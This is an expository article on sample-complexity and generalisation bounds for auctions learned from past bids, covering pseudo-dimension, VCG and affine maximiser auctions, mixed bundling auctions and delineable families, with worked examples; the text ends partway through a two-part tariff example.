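# Generalisation bounds for learned auctions and other optimisation procedures

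## Learning an auction from past bids: the problem and the basic tools

Generalisation bounds are theorems that relate a rule's performance on past data to its performance on new data. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed much of the basic theory for classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups. Computer scientists have since extended it to auctions, price lists and other procedures that produce their output by solving optimisation problems.

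Auctions are the leading case. Economists have traditionally assumed that a seller knows the probability distribution of the bidders' values, where a value is the most a bidder would pay. In *Learning Simple Auctions*, Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2016) object that nobody can write this distribution down exactly, and that an auction tuned to a slightly wrong distribution may earn very little under the true one. But an experienced seller usually has records of earlier bids and can use them to design an auction.

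### The seller's problem

Suppose a seller has records of N past sales. She works out what each of a range of auctions would have earned on those sales and picks the one with the highest average, $62. Should she expect about $62 from the next sale?

An auction that does well on past bids may earn nothing in the next sale. Suppose a seller has one item, two bidders, Ann and Bob, and records of N past sales. She looks up Bob's bid in her records and offers the item to Ann at the value Ann had in the matching record. If there is no match, she sets a price nobody would pay. Bob never gets the item. This auction is truthful, meaning that bidding one's true value is always a best choice, because Ann cannot influence her own price and Bob cannot gain by lying. On the N past sales, it earns Ann's full value every time. In the next sale, Bob's bid will almost surely match no record exactly, so the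 seller will earn nothing.

An *instance* is one input to the procedure, here a full profile of the bidders' values. Bids from a truthful auction reveal these values, but bids from a sale in which people bid below their values do not. The *parameters* are the numbers the seller sets, and the *family* is the set of all auctions she can obtain by varying them, each viewed as a function from instances to revenue between 0 and U. The *empirical optimum* is the member of the family with the best average revenue on the sample. Learning theorists assume that the N recorded instances and the next one are independent draws from one distribution, and usually nothing more. The guarantees below no longer apply if demand changes between the recorded sales and the next one.

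Write S(A) for the average revenue of auction A on the sample and E(A) for its expected revenue on a new instance. *Uniform convergence* holds when, with probability at least 1 − δ, every auction in the family has S(A) within ε of E(A). The *sample complexity* is the number of samples that suffices, or is needed, for a guarantee of this kind. Let Â be the empirical optimum and B the member with the highest expected revenue. Under uniform convergence,

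E(Â) ≥ S(Â) − ε ≥ S(B) − ε

≥ E(B) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because Â did at least as well as B on the sample, and the outer two follow from uniform convergence applied to Â and B. So the seller loses at most 2ε by optimising on her records instead of on the true distribution. If her search stops at an auction whose sample average is ρ short of the best, the same argument gives a loss of at most 2ε + ρ. This is useful in practice because finding the exact optimum is often computationally infeasible.

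Ann and Bob's auction belongs to the family of all possible look-up tables, for which uniform convergence fails at every sample size. A seller could guard against this by considering only a handful of auctions, but even the best of them may earn little revenue. In Morgenstern and Roughgarden's terms, representation error is the revenue she loses by restricting the family, and generalisation error is the revenue she loses by optimising on a sample. Enlarging the family lowers the representation error but raises the generalisation error.

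For a single auction, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the sample size is easy to find. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability that S(A) and E(A) differ by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2Nε²/U²). With U = $100, ε = $5 and δ = 0.05, the seller needs 738 records. For a family of K auctions the failure probabilities add up to at most K times as much, so it is enough that

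N ≥ (U²/2ε²) · ln(2K/δ).

A thousand auctions require 2,120 records and a million require 3,501. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm.

Prices and weights vary continuously, though, so K is infinite. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a crude way round this. A computer stores each parameter in 64 bits, so a family with one parameter has at most 2⁶⁴ members, and the seller needs about 9,600 records. The book notes that such a bound depends on the machine's number format. The bound is also loose, because it counts every setting as a different auction even though many settings may give the same results on the sample. The alternative is to count only the distinct results.

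### Shattering and VC dimension

This count is well understood for classifiers. A family of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if its members can produce every labelling of them, and the *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Classifiers that label a number positive when it lies below some threshold can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the larger of two points positive and the smaller negative, so their VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals on a line and 4 for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes.

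If a family shatters 2N points and the learner sees the labels of N of them, every labelling of the other N remains possible, so the labels seen don't help predict the rest. By Sauer's lemma, a family of VC dimension k produces at most (eN/k)ᵏ labellings of N points once N exceeds k + 1. This bound is polynomial in N, whereas the number of possible labellings is 2ᴺ. After some technical work, a union bound over the labellings the family produces replaces the union bound over K auctions. For classifiers, (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor.

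Linear classifiers are the baseline against which to judge everything that follows. In d dimensions such a classifier has a weight vector w and an offset b, and labels a point x positive when w·x + b > 0. Its VC dimension is d + 1. In the plane, a line can split three points in all eight ways if they do not lie on a line themselves. With four points either one sits inside the triangle formed by the others, and no line cuts it off from them, or the four make a quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The count is explicit too. Hyperplanes can label N points in at most

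2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 100 points in the plane that makes 9,902 labellings out of roughly 10³⁰. The count is this easy because a point's label depends only on which side of one boundary it lies, so the labelling changes only when the boundary sweeps across a point.

The VC dimension equals the number of parameters here, but not in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of classifiers on the real line, built from sin(θx), that has a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension. So the number of parameters in a class of auctions is not enough to bound its complexity, and we also need to know how revenue depends on those parameters.

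### From labels to revenue

Revenue is a number rather than a label, so the definition needs adjusting. A family of real-valued functions shatters a set of instances if each instance can be assigned a target value so that functions in the family realise every pattern of above and below the targets. The *pseudo-dimension*, which David Pollard introduced in 1984, is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. It equals the VC dimension of the classifiers that take an instance and a number t and output whether the function's value exceeds t (Mohri, *Foundations of Machine Learning*, lecture slides). Linear functions in d dimensions have pseudo-dimension d + 1.

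Suppose a seller offers one item to one buyer at a posted price. The seller earns the price if the buyer's value is at least the price, and nothing otherwise. Consider two instances, one with value $4 and target $1, and the other with value $6 and target $3.

| Price | Revenue at value $4 (target $1) | Revenue at value $6 (target $3) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00, above | $2.00, below |
| $3.50 | $3.50, above | $3.50, above |
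| $5.00 | $0, below | $5.00, above |
| $7.00 | $0, below | $0, below |

All four patterns occur, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 2. As the price rises from zero, revenue on any one instance rises past its target at most once and drops back at most once. With three instances, the pattern can change at most six times, so at most seven patterns occur, but shattering requires eight. This one-parameter class therefore has pseudo-dimension 2.

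The standard bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all members of the family have sample averages within

ε = O( U·√(Pdim/N) + U·√(ln(1/δ)/N) )

of their expectations, where Pdim is the pseudo-dimension and O(·) hides a constant factor. The error shrinks like U times the square root of Pdim/N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. U has to appear because it measures how far a single rare instance can move the average. Many authors use a slightly weaker version with a simpler proof, such as the one Morgenstern and Roughgarden quote, in which N of order (U/ε)²·(Pdim·ln(U/ε) + ln(1/δ)) samples suffice.

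The constants in these bounds are large. With the explicit ones in Mohri's slides, the seller who wants to be within $5 on a scale of $100 needs about 23,500 records to choose one posted price, more than the 9,600 that came from counting machine numbers. Theorists use these bounds mainly to see how N has to grow with U, ε and the complexity of the family. For families of real-valued functions, a finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence but not necessary.

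*Rademacher complexity* measures the same thing in a different way. Fix a sample v¹, …, vᴺ, attach to each instance a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the family pick the member that correlates best with the signs:

average over signs of [ max over A of (1/N)·Σ σᵢ·rev(A, vⁱ) ].

This is the empirical version, and its average over samples is the Rademacher complexity. Since the signs are random, a high score means that the family can fit noise. A single fixed auction scores zero. For posted prices on the two instances above, the best scores are 4 for the signs (+,+), 3 for (−,+), and 0 for the other two combinations, which average to 1.75. The look-up tables from Ann and Bob's sale, with Ann's values at $4 and $6, score 2.5. With only two records, the two families' scores are close. As N grows, though, the score for posted prices falls towards zero like U/√N, while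 the score for the look-up tables stays at half of Ann's average value.

The bound from Rademacher complexity has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, no member of the family has a sample average that exceeds its expectation by more than twice the Rademacher complexity plus U·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution, which can make its bound sharper than the one from pseudo-dimension, but it is computationally hard to estimate for some families. The pseudo-dimension bound holds for all distributions, and a counting argument often suffices to bound the pseudo-dimension itself.

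### Second-price and VCG auctions

In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of $10, $7 and $3, the first bidder gets the item for $7. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid anything other than what the item is worth to her.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG auction extends the idea to m items and to bidders who may value bundles differently from the sum of their parts. It chooses the allocation that maximises total value and charges each bidder the loss her presence causes the others. If a is the chosen allocation, bidder i pays

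(the most the other bidders could get if i were absent) − (what the other bidders get under a).

In the example above, the others could get $7 without the first bidder and get $0 with her, so she pays $7. The other two don't reduce what anyone else gets, so they pay nothing. The auction is truthful because a bidder's value minus her payment equals everyone's total value under a, minus a quantity she cannot affect. She therefore does best when the auction maximises the true total, which it does when she bids honestly.

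VCG is efficient, but it can earn very little. Likhodedov and Sandholm (2004), in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a bidder who values an item at between 2 and 3 and faces rivals who value it at between 0 and 1. The second-price rule never brings in more than 1, although a price of 2 would always sell. Bundling can matter as much. If Ann values two items at $5 and $1 and Bob values them at $1 and $5, selling them separately by VCG earns $2, and selling them as one package by a second-price auction earns $6. The seller needs some information about the bidders to choose such a price or bundle. Likhodedov and Sandholm also showed that no deterministic truthful auction designed without such information can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible revenue.

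### How the subject began

Nobody knows the revenue-maximising auction in general, even for two bidders and two items. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having an algorithm design the auction, which they called automated mechanism design. Their early algorithms took as input a probability for every possible set of values, and the number of probabilities soon becomes unmanageable. With five items there are 32 bundles, and if a bidder can place any of ten values on each, she has 10³² possible valuations.

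Likhodedov and Sandholm restricted their search to variants of VCG with a weight for each bidder and a boost for each bundle she might win, which are a special case of affine maximiser auctions. They looked for weights and boosts that gave high revenue, estimating the revenue of each setting by running the auction on 100,000 sampled instances. With two bidders, two items and values uniform between 0 and 1, VCG earns 2/3 on average, and the search found auctions earning about 0.87. When one bidder tended to have much higher values than the other, revenue rose from 2.85 to 4.20. A follow-up, *Approximating Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (Likhodedov and Sandholm, 2005), used economic reasoning to speed up the search. In the 2004 experiments, the researchers sampled from distributions they had specified, so they could always draw more samples. A seller with a fixed set of records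 cannot do this, so the number of samples becomes the central issue for her.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2016), in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design*, gave the first sample bounds for these families and explained why linear classifiers are a poor guide. A linear classifier's prediction depends on its parameters in a simple way, and nearby parameters give similar classifiers. Computing the revenue of a VCG-style auction on a single instance, however, requires solving n + 1 optimisation problems: one to find the allocation, and one for each of the n bidders' payments, with that bidder left out. With five bidders and ten items, each problem ranges over some 60 million allocations. A small change in a boost can alter the solution of any of these problems, and can either raise or lower revenue. Raising the boost on an allocation can increase what bidders pay while that allocation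 is the runner-up, and can reduce it once the allocation wins.

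## Writing revenue as a function of the auction's parameters

How reliably a sample predicts an auction's expected revenue depends on how revenue varies with the auction's parameters, so the analysis starts by writing revenue as a function of them. Most auctions in this literature are affine maximiser auctions (AMAs), which Kevin Roberts introduced in 1979. An AMA modifies the VCG auction by multiplying each bidder i's bids by a weight wᵢ > 0 and adding a boost λ(a), an amount of money that the seller chooses, to the total value of each allocation a.

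### The affine maximiser auction

Write vᵢ(a) for the value bidder i places on the items she gets under allocation a. The seller collects the bids and picks the allocation a* that achieves

W = max over a of [ w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + λ(a) ].

To set bidder i's payment, she solves the same problem with that bidder's term left out and calls the result W₋ᵢ. Bidder i pays

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) · ( W₋ᵢ − [ W − wᵢvᵢ(a*) ] ).

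The square bracket contains the other bidders' weighted values under a*, plus the boost on a*. The payment is still the loss that bidder i's presence causes, but with the weights and boosts included, and dividing by wᵢ converts it to money. When every weight is 1 and every boost is 0, the auction is VCG.

Rearranging the formula shows that a truthful bidder's gain, her value minus her payment, is (W − W₋ᵢ)/wᵢ. Lying cannot raise it, for the same reason as in VCG. Her gain is also never negative, because adding a bidder with non-negative values cannot lower the maximum. Both properties hold for every choice of weights and boosts, so the seller can search over the parameters without constraints, as *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) points out.

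In the lopsided one-item sale from the previous section, if Ann's value is 2.4 and Bob's is 0.9, VCG earns 0.9. If the seller gives Bob a weight of 2, his bid counts as 1.8, and Ann still wins but pays 1.8. If the seller instead puts a boost of 2 on the allocation in which nobody gets the item, Ann pays 2, so the boost works as a reserve price. But once Bob's weight w passes about 2.67, his weighted bid beats Ann's, and he wins the item for 2.4/w, which is less than 0.9. Revenue then drops from almost 2.4 to just under 0.9.

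### One allocation and n payments

Adding up the payments gives the revenue on one instance:

revenue = [ v₁(a*) + … + vₙ(a*) ] − [ (W − W₋₁)/w₁ + … + (W − W₋ₙ)/wₙ ].

This is the total value of the chosen allocation minus what the bidders keep. Finding W and the W₋ᵢ takes the n + 1 optimisations described earlier. Each is over (n+1)ᵐ allocations, since each of the m items can go to any of the n bidders or stay with the seller.

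The formula also shows that revenue can jump only when a* changes. W and the W₋ᵢ are maxima of expressions that vary continuously with the weights and boosts, so their slopes can change but they cannot jump. When a* changes, the old and new allocations are tied in weighted and boosted value, but they usually differ in actual value, so the first bracket can jump. *Mixed Bundling Auctions* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2006) proved this for auctions without weights. If the seller varies the boost on one allocation and holds everything else fixed, revenue on a given instance is piecewise linear with a single jump, whose size is the change in the bidders' total value.

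### The families

An AMA with one boost per allocation has far more parameters than a seller can usually handle, so researchers have studied several smaller families of AMAs.

| Family | What the seller sets | Parameters | 2 bidders, 2 items | 5 bidders, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | a weight per bidder, a boost per allocation | n + (n+1)ᵐ | 11 | 60,466,181 |
| λ-auction | a boost per allocation | (n+1)ᵐ | 9 | 60,466,176 |
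| Virtual valuation combinatorial auction (VVCA) | a weight per bidder, a boost for each bundle each bidder might win | n + n·2ᵐ | 10 | 5,125 |
| Mixed bundling auction with reserve prices (MBARP) | a reserve price per item, one boost | m + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Mixed bundling auction (MBA) | one boost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A λ-auction is an AMA in which all the weights are 1. A VVCA, the family that Likhodedov and Sandholm searched, lets the weights vary, but its boost for an allocation is a sum of one term per bidder, each depending only on the bundle that bidder gets. Neither family contains the other. For example, a λ-auction can boost only the allocation that gives item 1 to Ann and item 2 to Bob, but a VVCA cannot, because a boost for Ann winning item 1 also applies when item 2 goes unsold.

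Jehiel and colleagues also proposed the MBA. It has a single parameter c, which the seller adds as a boost to any allocation that gives one bidder all the items. At c = 0 this is VCG, and at a high enough c it always sells everything as one package. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Mixed-bundling auctions with reserve prices*, added a reserve price rⱼ for each item j, which the seller counts as her own value for keeping the item. They point out that these auctions are both λ-auctions and VVCAs. The seller can either add rⱼ to the boost of every allocation that leaves item j unsold, which makes a λ-auction, or subtract rⱼ from the boost for every bundle that includes item j, which makes a VVCA. The two sets of boosts differ by the same constant on every allocation, and this constant cancels out of every payment.

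Adding parameters doesn't always raise revenue much. For two bidders and two items, with all values independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best MBA has c = 1/3 and earns 0.786, against 0.667 for VCG. Tang and Sandholm calculated that the best MBARP earns 0.871, with reserve prices of 0.577 and a boost of 0.265. They then started a hill-climbing search over all AMAs from that point, which raised revenue only to 0.872. Better AMAs may exist, though, because hill climbing can get stuck at a local optimum.

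An auction this simple is known to be optimal in one setting. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, considered two bidders who value a pair of items at the sum of the items' values, with each value uniform between s and s + 1. They proved that, for s of at least 91/15 (about 6.07), the best auction gives packages an advantage of 1/3 over split sales and sets a reserve price slightly above 2s on the pair. It earns at least as much as any truthful auction in which bidders never lose by taking part, including those that use lotteries. The result settles one case of the two-bidder, two-item problem, and they also checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Their auction is a λ-auction but not an MBARP as defined above, because its reserve price applies to the pair and not to each item.

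Revenue from AMAs and VVCAs is not piecewise linear in the weights, because the payment formula divides by them. Bob's payment of 2.4/w above, for example, is a curve. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2018), in *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, restore piecewise linearity by describing the same auctions with more coordinates than they have parameters, of order n(n+1)ᵐ for AMAs and n²·2ᵐ for VVCAs. The ratios wⱼ/wᵢ and λ(a)/wᵢ can serve as coordinates, since every payment is linear in them once the bidders' values and the allocations in the formula are fixed. The paper also considers AMAs in which the seller may boost only the allocations on a fixed list, which lets her choose the number of boosts.

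Some truthful auctions are not AMAs. Jehiel and colleagues describe one that sells a single item to Ann for twice Bob's value if her value is higher than that, sells it to Bob on the same terms with the roles reversed, and otherwise leaves it unsold. In an AMA, the choice between selling to Ann and keeping the item depends on Ann's value and the parameters, but not on Bob's value. The look-up table that overfitted Ann's past bids also violates this condition, so restricting the search to AMAs excludes it. Roberts proved that AMAs are the only truthful mechanisms when people can have any preferences over whole outcomes, but his theorem does not cover ordinary auctions, where bidders care only about what they win themselves. Restricting the search to AMAs may therefore reduce revenue even with unlimited data.

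### A worked example

This example comes from a proof by Balcan and colleagues. Ann and Bob bid for two items in an MBA with boost c. Each item alone is worth 3 to each bidder. The pair is worth 3 to each bidder in profile A and 4 in profile B. There are 3² = 9 allocations.

| Allocations | Number | Boosted total, profile A | Boosted total, profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item each | 2 | 6 | 6 |
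| Both items to one bidder | 2 | 3 + c | 4 + c |
| One item sold, one unsold | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing sold | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In profile A, the seller gives each bidder one item as long as c is at most 3. To find Ann's payment, she solves again without Ann. The total is then 3 if Bob gets one item and 3 + c if he gets both, so W₋ᵢ is 3 + c. Under the chosen allocation, Bob's value is 3 and there is no boost, so Ann pays (3 + c) − 3 = c. By symmetry Bob also pays c, and the revenue is 2c. Once c exceeds 3, one bidder, say Ann, gets both items. Without her, the best total is still 3 + c. With her, Bob gets nothing and the boost is c, so she pays (3 + c) − c = 3. Removing Bob doesn't change the allocation, so he pays 0 and the revenue is 3.

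In profile B the pair's value is 4 instead of 3, so the same steps give a switch at c = 2.

| Profile | Boost | Allocation | Ann pays | Bob pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | c ≤ 3 | one item each | c | c | 2c |
| A | c > 3 | both to Ann | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | c ≤ 2 | one item each | 1 + c | 1 + c | 2 + 2c |
| B | c > 2 | both to Ann | 4 | 0 | 4 |

So in profile B revenue climbs from 2 to 6 as c goes from 0 to 2, and then drops to 4. At c = 2 each bidder pays 3, her full value for her item, so the seller collects the total value of 6. Just above c = 2 the boost makes the seller choose a less valuable allocation, in which Ann pays 4 for a pair worth 4 to her. The seller still collects the total value, but that is now only 4. In profile A the same thing happens at c = 3, where revenue drops from 6 to 3.

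### Why arguments from smoothness fail

The seller cannot handle a continuous parameter by applying the bound for finite families to a grid, because revenue can jump between nearby parameters. With the grid c = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 3, she would have to argue that every other auction in the family behaves almost like its nearest neighbour among these 301. In profile B, though, the auctions with c = 2 and c = 2.001 earn 6 and 4. A finer grid does not solve the problem, because the jump comes at a different place for each instance. If the pair is worth 3 + x to each bidder, with x between 0 and 3, the revenue is 2x + 2c up to c = 3 − x and 3 + x after that. The jump at c = 3 − x can therefore fall anywhere between 0 and 3. For any grid fixed in advance, some distribution of bids puts the jumps between two of its points.

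With only one boost, part of the argument still works. Revenue in an MBA rises slowly before its jump and never rises after it, so she can round any c down to the next grid point and lose very little. This helps her find a good auction, but it does not guarantee that the sample average is accurate for the auctions between grid points. Rounding also fails once there are many boosts, because raising a boost can make revenue jump up or down, depending on whether the new allocation is worth more to the bidders than the old one, so neither rounding up nor rounding down is safe.

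Averaging over bids can smooth the jumps away. Jehiel and colleagues show that expected revenue is a differentiable function of the boosts whenever the bidders' values have a continuous density. In their example with two bidders, two items and uniform values, the expected revenue of an MBA is

2/3 + c − 3c² + 4c³ − (5/2)c⁴ + (3/5)c⁵

for c between 0 and 1, which has no jumps at all. But the seller doesn't see this curve. She sees the average over N recorded instances, which can have as many as N jumps. The worst-case guarantees must also cover distributions that have no density, such as one that always produces profile B, and then the expected revenue has the same jump as the revenue on a single instance.

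Another option is to replace the revenue with a smoother function. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) describes a training method for AMAs that replaces the hard choice of the best allocation with a softmax, a weighted average that puts most of its weight on the best options. As the softmax gets sharper, the smoothed revenue approaches the true revenue, but it also gets steeper near the jumps, which brings back the problem that smoothing was meant to avoid.

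A linear classifier's label also jumps, but it depends only on the sign of w·x + b, which is linear in the parameters. If the parameters move by a distance η, w·x + b changes by at most η·√(‖x‖² + 1), where ‖x‖ is the length of x, so only points close to the boundary can change their label. For a fixed point x, a single hyperplane separates the parameters that label it positive from those that label it negative. In an AMA, by contrast, revenue can bend or jump wherever two allocations tie in any of the n + 1 optimisations.

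The instances are also harder to picture than the points a classifier sorts. An instance in an auction lists every bidder's value for every bundle, which comes to 5,120 numbers for five bidders and ten items. The instances on which an auction earns more than some target need not fill one side of a hyperplane or form any other simple shape. In the example with c = 2, when only the extra value x of the pair varies, revenue is 2x + 4 for x up to 1 and 3 + x after that. The instances with revenue above 5 therefore form two separate intervals, one with x between 0.5 and 1 and the other with x greater than 2. If the seller instead holds the instance fixed and varies c, revenue is a much simpler function, with two straight lines and one jump.

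## Counting behaviours by fixing the bids and varying the parameters

To bound a family's pseudo-dimension, theorists have to count the patterns of above and below that its auctions can produce on N instances. As the curves for profiles A and B suggest, they can do this by holding the instances fixed, moving through the parameter space, and counting how often the pattern changes.

### Dual functions

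The revenues form a table with one row for every possible instance and one column for every parameter setting. Each cell contains the revenue that the column's auction earns on the row's instance. Each column is a member of the family, a function that assigns a revenue to each instance. Each row is the *dual function* of its instance and gives the revenue on that instance at each parameter setting.

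Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, take this notion of duality from earlier work by Assouad and explain why rows are easier to handle than columns. A column is a function on a set of instances, such as bid profiles, integer programs or pairs of DNA strings, where smoothness has no obvious meaning. A row is a function on Euclidean space, with one dimension per parameter, where slopes and boundaries have their usual meaning.

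In the table, a family shatters N instances if the columns, restricted to those N rows, contain all 2ᴺ patterns of above and below. An upper limit on the number of patterns therefore gives an upper limit on N.

### Mixed bundling auctions have pseudo-dimension 2

The mixed bundling auction (MBA) has a single parameter, the boost c, so its dual functions are curves over c ≥ 0. Balcan and colleagues (2016) used these curves to show that the family's pseudo-dimension is exactly 2. Their proof first shows that revenue on any instance rises and then falls as c grows.

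Fix an instance. Let G be the highest value that any one bidder places on the full set of items, and let D be the highest total value of any allocation that does not give everything to one bidder. The boost counts only when one bidder gets everything, so

W = max( D, G + c ).

Leaving out bidder i gives W₋ᵢ = max( D₋ᵢ, G₋ᵢ + c ), where D₋ᵢ and G₋ᵢ are the same two numbers without her. As c rises, each of these maxima stays flat up to some point and then climbs at slope 1. All the weights are 1, so the revenue formula becomes

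revenue = (value of the chosen allocation) − n·W + W₋₁ + … + W₋ₙ.

The seller switches to selling everything as one package at c* = D − G. If G is at least D, she sells the package from the start, and only the formula for boosts above c* applies. Below c*, the chosen allocation is worth D and W also equals D, so

revenue = (1 − n)·D + W₋₁ + … + W₋ₙ,

which never falls as c rises. Above c*, the allocation is worth G and W equals G + c, so

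revenue = (1 − n)·G − n·c + W₋₁ + … + W₋ₙ.

Here the term −n·c decreases at rate n, and the sum of the n maxima increases at rate at most n, so revenue never rises as c increases. At c*, revenue drops by D − G = c*, as in profiles A and B.

The rest of the argument is the one for posted prices, now with N instances and a target for each. Revenue on any one instance can pass above its target at most once and fall back at most once, so N instances contribute at most 2N thresholds. These cut the half-line into at most 2N + 1 intervals, some of which may be single points, and the pattern is constant on each interval. A family that shatters the N instances must produce 2ᴺ patterns, so

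2ᴺ ≤ 2N + 1.

This inequality holds for N = 2 (4 ≤ 5) but fails for N = 3 (8 > 7) and every larger N, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 2.

The lower bound uses profile A with target 3 and profile B with target 4, where revenue equal to the target counts as below it.

| | c = 0 | c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A (target 3) | 0, below | 3, below | 4, above | 5, above |
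| Profile B (target 4) | 2, below | 5, above | 6, above | 4, below |

All four patterns occur, so the family shatters the two profiles. The same construction works for more items and bidders. Balcan and colleagues let two bidders value any bundle containing at least half the items (rounded down) at 3, raise the value of the full set to 4 in the second profile, and give all other bidders values of zero. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 2 whenever there are at least two bidders and two items. This is no higher than for a single posted price, even as the optimisation problems inside the auction grow.

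The counting argument works for any one-parameter family whose dual functions each cross any given target at most B times. N instances then divide the parameter line into at most BN + 1 intervals, so shattering them requires 2ᴺ ≤ BN + 1, as Balcan and colleagues show in their 2019 paper. This limits N to 2, 5, 9 and 13 for B = 2, 10, 100 and 1,000, so the pseudo-dimension grows only with the logarithm of B. The classifiers built from sin(θx) have infinite VC dimension because no such B exists for them. For a fixed nonzero x, the sign of sin(θx) changes infinitely often as θ varies.

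### Delineable families

With two or more parameters, intervals give way to regions, and hyperplanes take the place of thresholds. A hyperplane is a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three-dimensional space. In their 2018 paper, Balcan and colleagues call a family *(d,t)-delineable* if it meets two conditions:

- Each member of the family corresponds to a vector p of d parameters.
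- For every instance, there are t hyperplanes that cut the parameter space into regions, and profit on that instance is a linear function of p within each region.

Profit here means revenue minus the seller's costs, and a linear function may include a constant term. The hyperplanes can differ between instances, but t of them must suffice for every instance. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Item Profit Maximization* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2025), the journal version of that work, reports that many pricing, auction and lottery mechanisms share this piecewise linear structure. MBAs are (1, n+1)-delineable, because revenue can bend or jump only where W or one of the n maxima W₋ᵢ changes slope.

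The main theorem is that a (d,t)-delineable family has pseudo-dimension O(d log(dt)). The proof extends the interval count to d dimensions. It uses the fact that k hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d) ≤ (k + 1)ᵈ

regions. Suppose the family shatters N instances with targets z₁, …, z_N. Then there are 2ᴺ parameter vectors, one for each pattern, and the question is how many different patterns the parameter space has room for. Assume for the moment that none of these vectors lies exactly on a hyperplane.

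Together, the t hyperplanes from each of the N instances divide the parameter space into at most (Nt + 1)ᵈ regions. Within each region, profit is linear on every instance, because no hyperplane passes through the region.

Next, cut each region again. Within a region, profit on instance i equals aᵢ·p + bᵢ for some fixed vector aᵢ and number bᵢ. The points where this equals the target zᵢ form a hyperplane, with profit above the target on one side and below it on the other. If aᵢ is zero, profit is constant and no cut is necessary. The N instances give at most N such hyperplanes, which divide the region into at most (N + 1)ᵈ pieces. Within a piece, profit never crosses a target, so all its parameter vectors produce the same pattern and at most one of the 2ᴺ vectors can lie there. Hence

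2ᴺ ≤ (Nt + 1)ᵈ · (N + 1)ᵈ ≤ (4N²t)ᵈ,

and taking logarithms gives

N ≤ 2d·log₂N + d·log₂(4t).

N appears on both sides, but log₂N grows slowly enough that 2d·log₂N is at most N/2 + 2d·log₂(2.13d) for every N. Substituting this and solving for N yields

N ≤ 4d·log₂(2.13d) + 2d·log₂(4t),

which is O(d log(dt)). Balcan and colleagues count the regions slightly differently and arrive at the same order.

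Some of the 2ᴺ vectors may lie exactly on a hyperplane and so belong to none of the regions. To fix this, we can replace each of the Nt hyperplanes with two parallel copies, one just to either side of it. Because there are finitely many vectors, the copies can be close enough that vectors on the original lie between them and all others lie outside. If any vectors lie on the target hyperplanes, we can shift those hyperplanes slightly to move them off the vectors. The proof then works with 2t in place of t, provided that profit is also linear along each hyperplane. Doubling t adds only 2d to the bound, so the order does not change.

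For MBAs, the theorem gives a bound of O(log n), which grows with the number of bidders, whereas the direct proof gives a bound of 2. The theorem uses only the number of places where revenue can bend or jump. The direct proof also uses the fact that revenue rises and then falls, which means most bends cannot produce a new crossing.

### A two-part tariff

A two-part tariff charges an entry fee and a price per unit. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Revenue-Maximizing Two-Part Tariffs*, Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm recall an early analysis, from 1971, of whether Disneyland should charge a high entrance fee and make the rides free, or charge little for entry and sell each ride separately. Coffee machines that work only with the maker's pods have the same price structure.

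In an example from the 2018 paper by Balcan and colleagues, a seller has at most four units and faces one buyer, who values one, two, three and four units at 6, 9, 11 and 12. If the entry fee is f and the unit price is u, the buyer pays f + qu for q units and nothing if she buys none. She picks the quantity that maximises her value minus her payment. She has five options, including buying nothing, so there are ten pairs of options. For each pair, the tariffs (f, u) that leave her indifferent form a line in the plane.

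| Options | Indifferent when |
|---|---|
| nothing or 1 unit | f + u = 6 |
| nothing or 2 units | f + 2u = 9 |
| nothing or 3 units | f + 3u = 11 |
| nothing or 4 units | f + 4u = 12 |
| 1 or 2 units | u = 3 |
| 1 or 3 units | u = 2.5 |
| 1 or 4 units | u = 2 |
| 2 or 3 units | u = 2 |
| 2 or 4 units | u = 1.5 |
| 3 or 4 units | u = 1 |

With κ units for sale, the same count gives κ(κ+1)/2 lines, so the family is (2, 10)-delineable for four units. Even in this example, ten lines are more than necessary. Two of them coincide at u = 2, and the lines at u = 1.5 and u = 2.5 don't affect the outcome because the buyer prefers a third option at those prices. At u = 2.5, for example, the buyer prefers two units to either one or three. The plane contains only five kinds of outcome.

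| Unit price | Units bought | If the fee is below | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 4 | 12 − 4u | f + 4u |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 11 − 3u | f + 3u |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 9 − 2u | f + 2u |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 6 − u | f + u |

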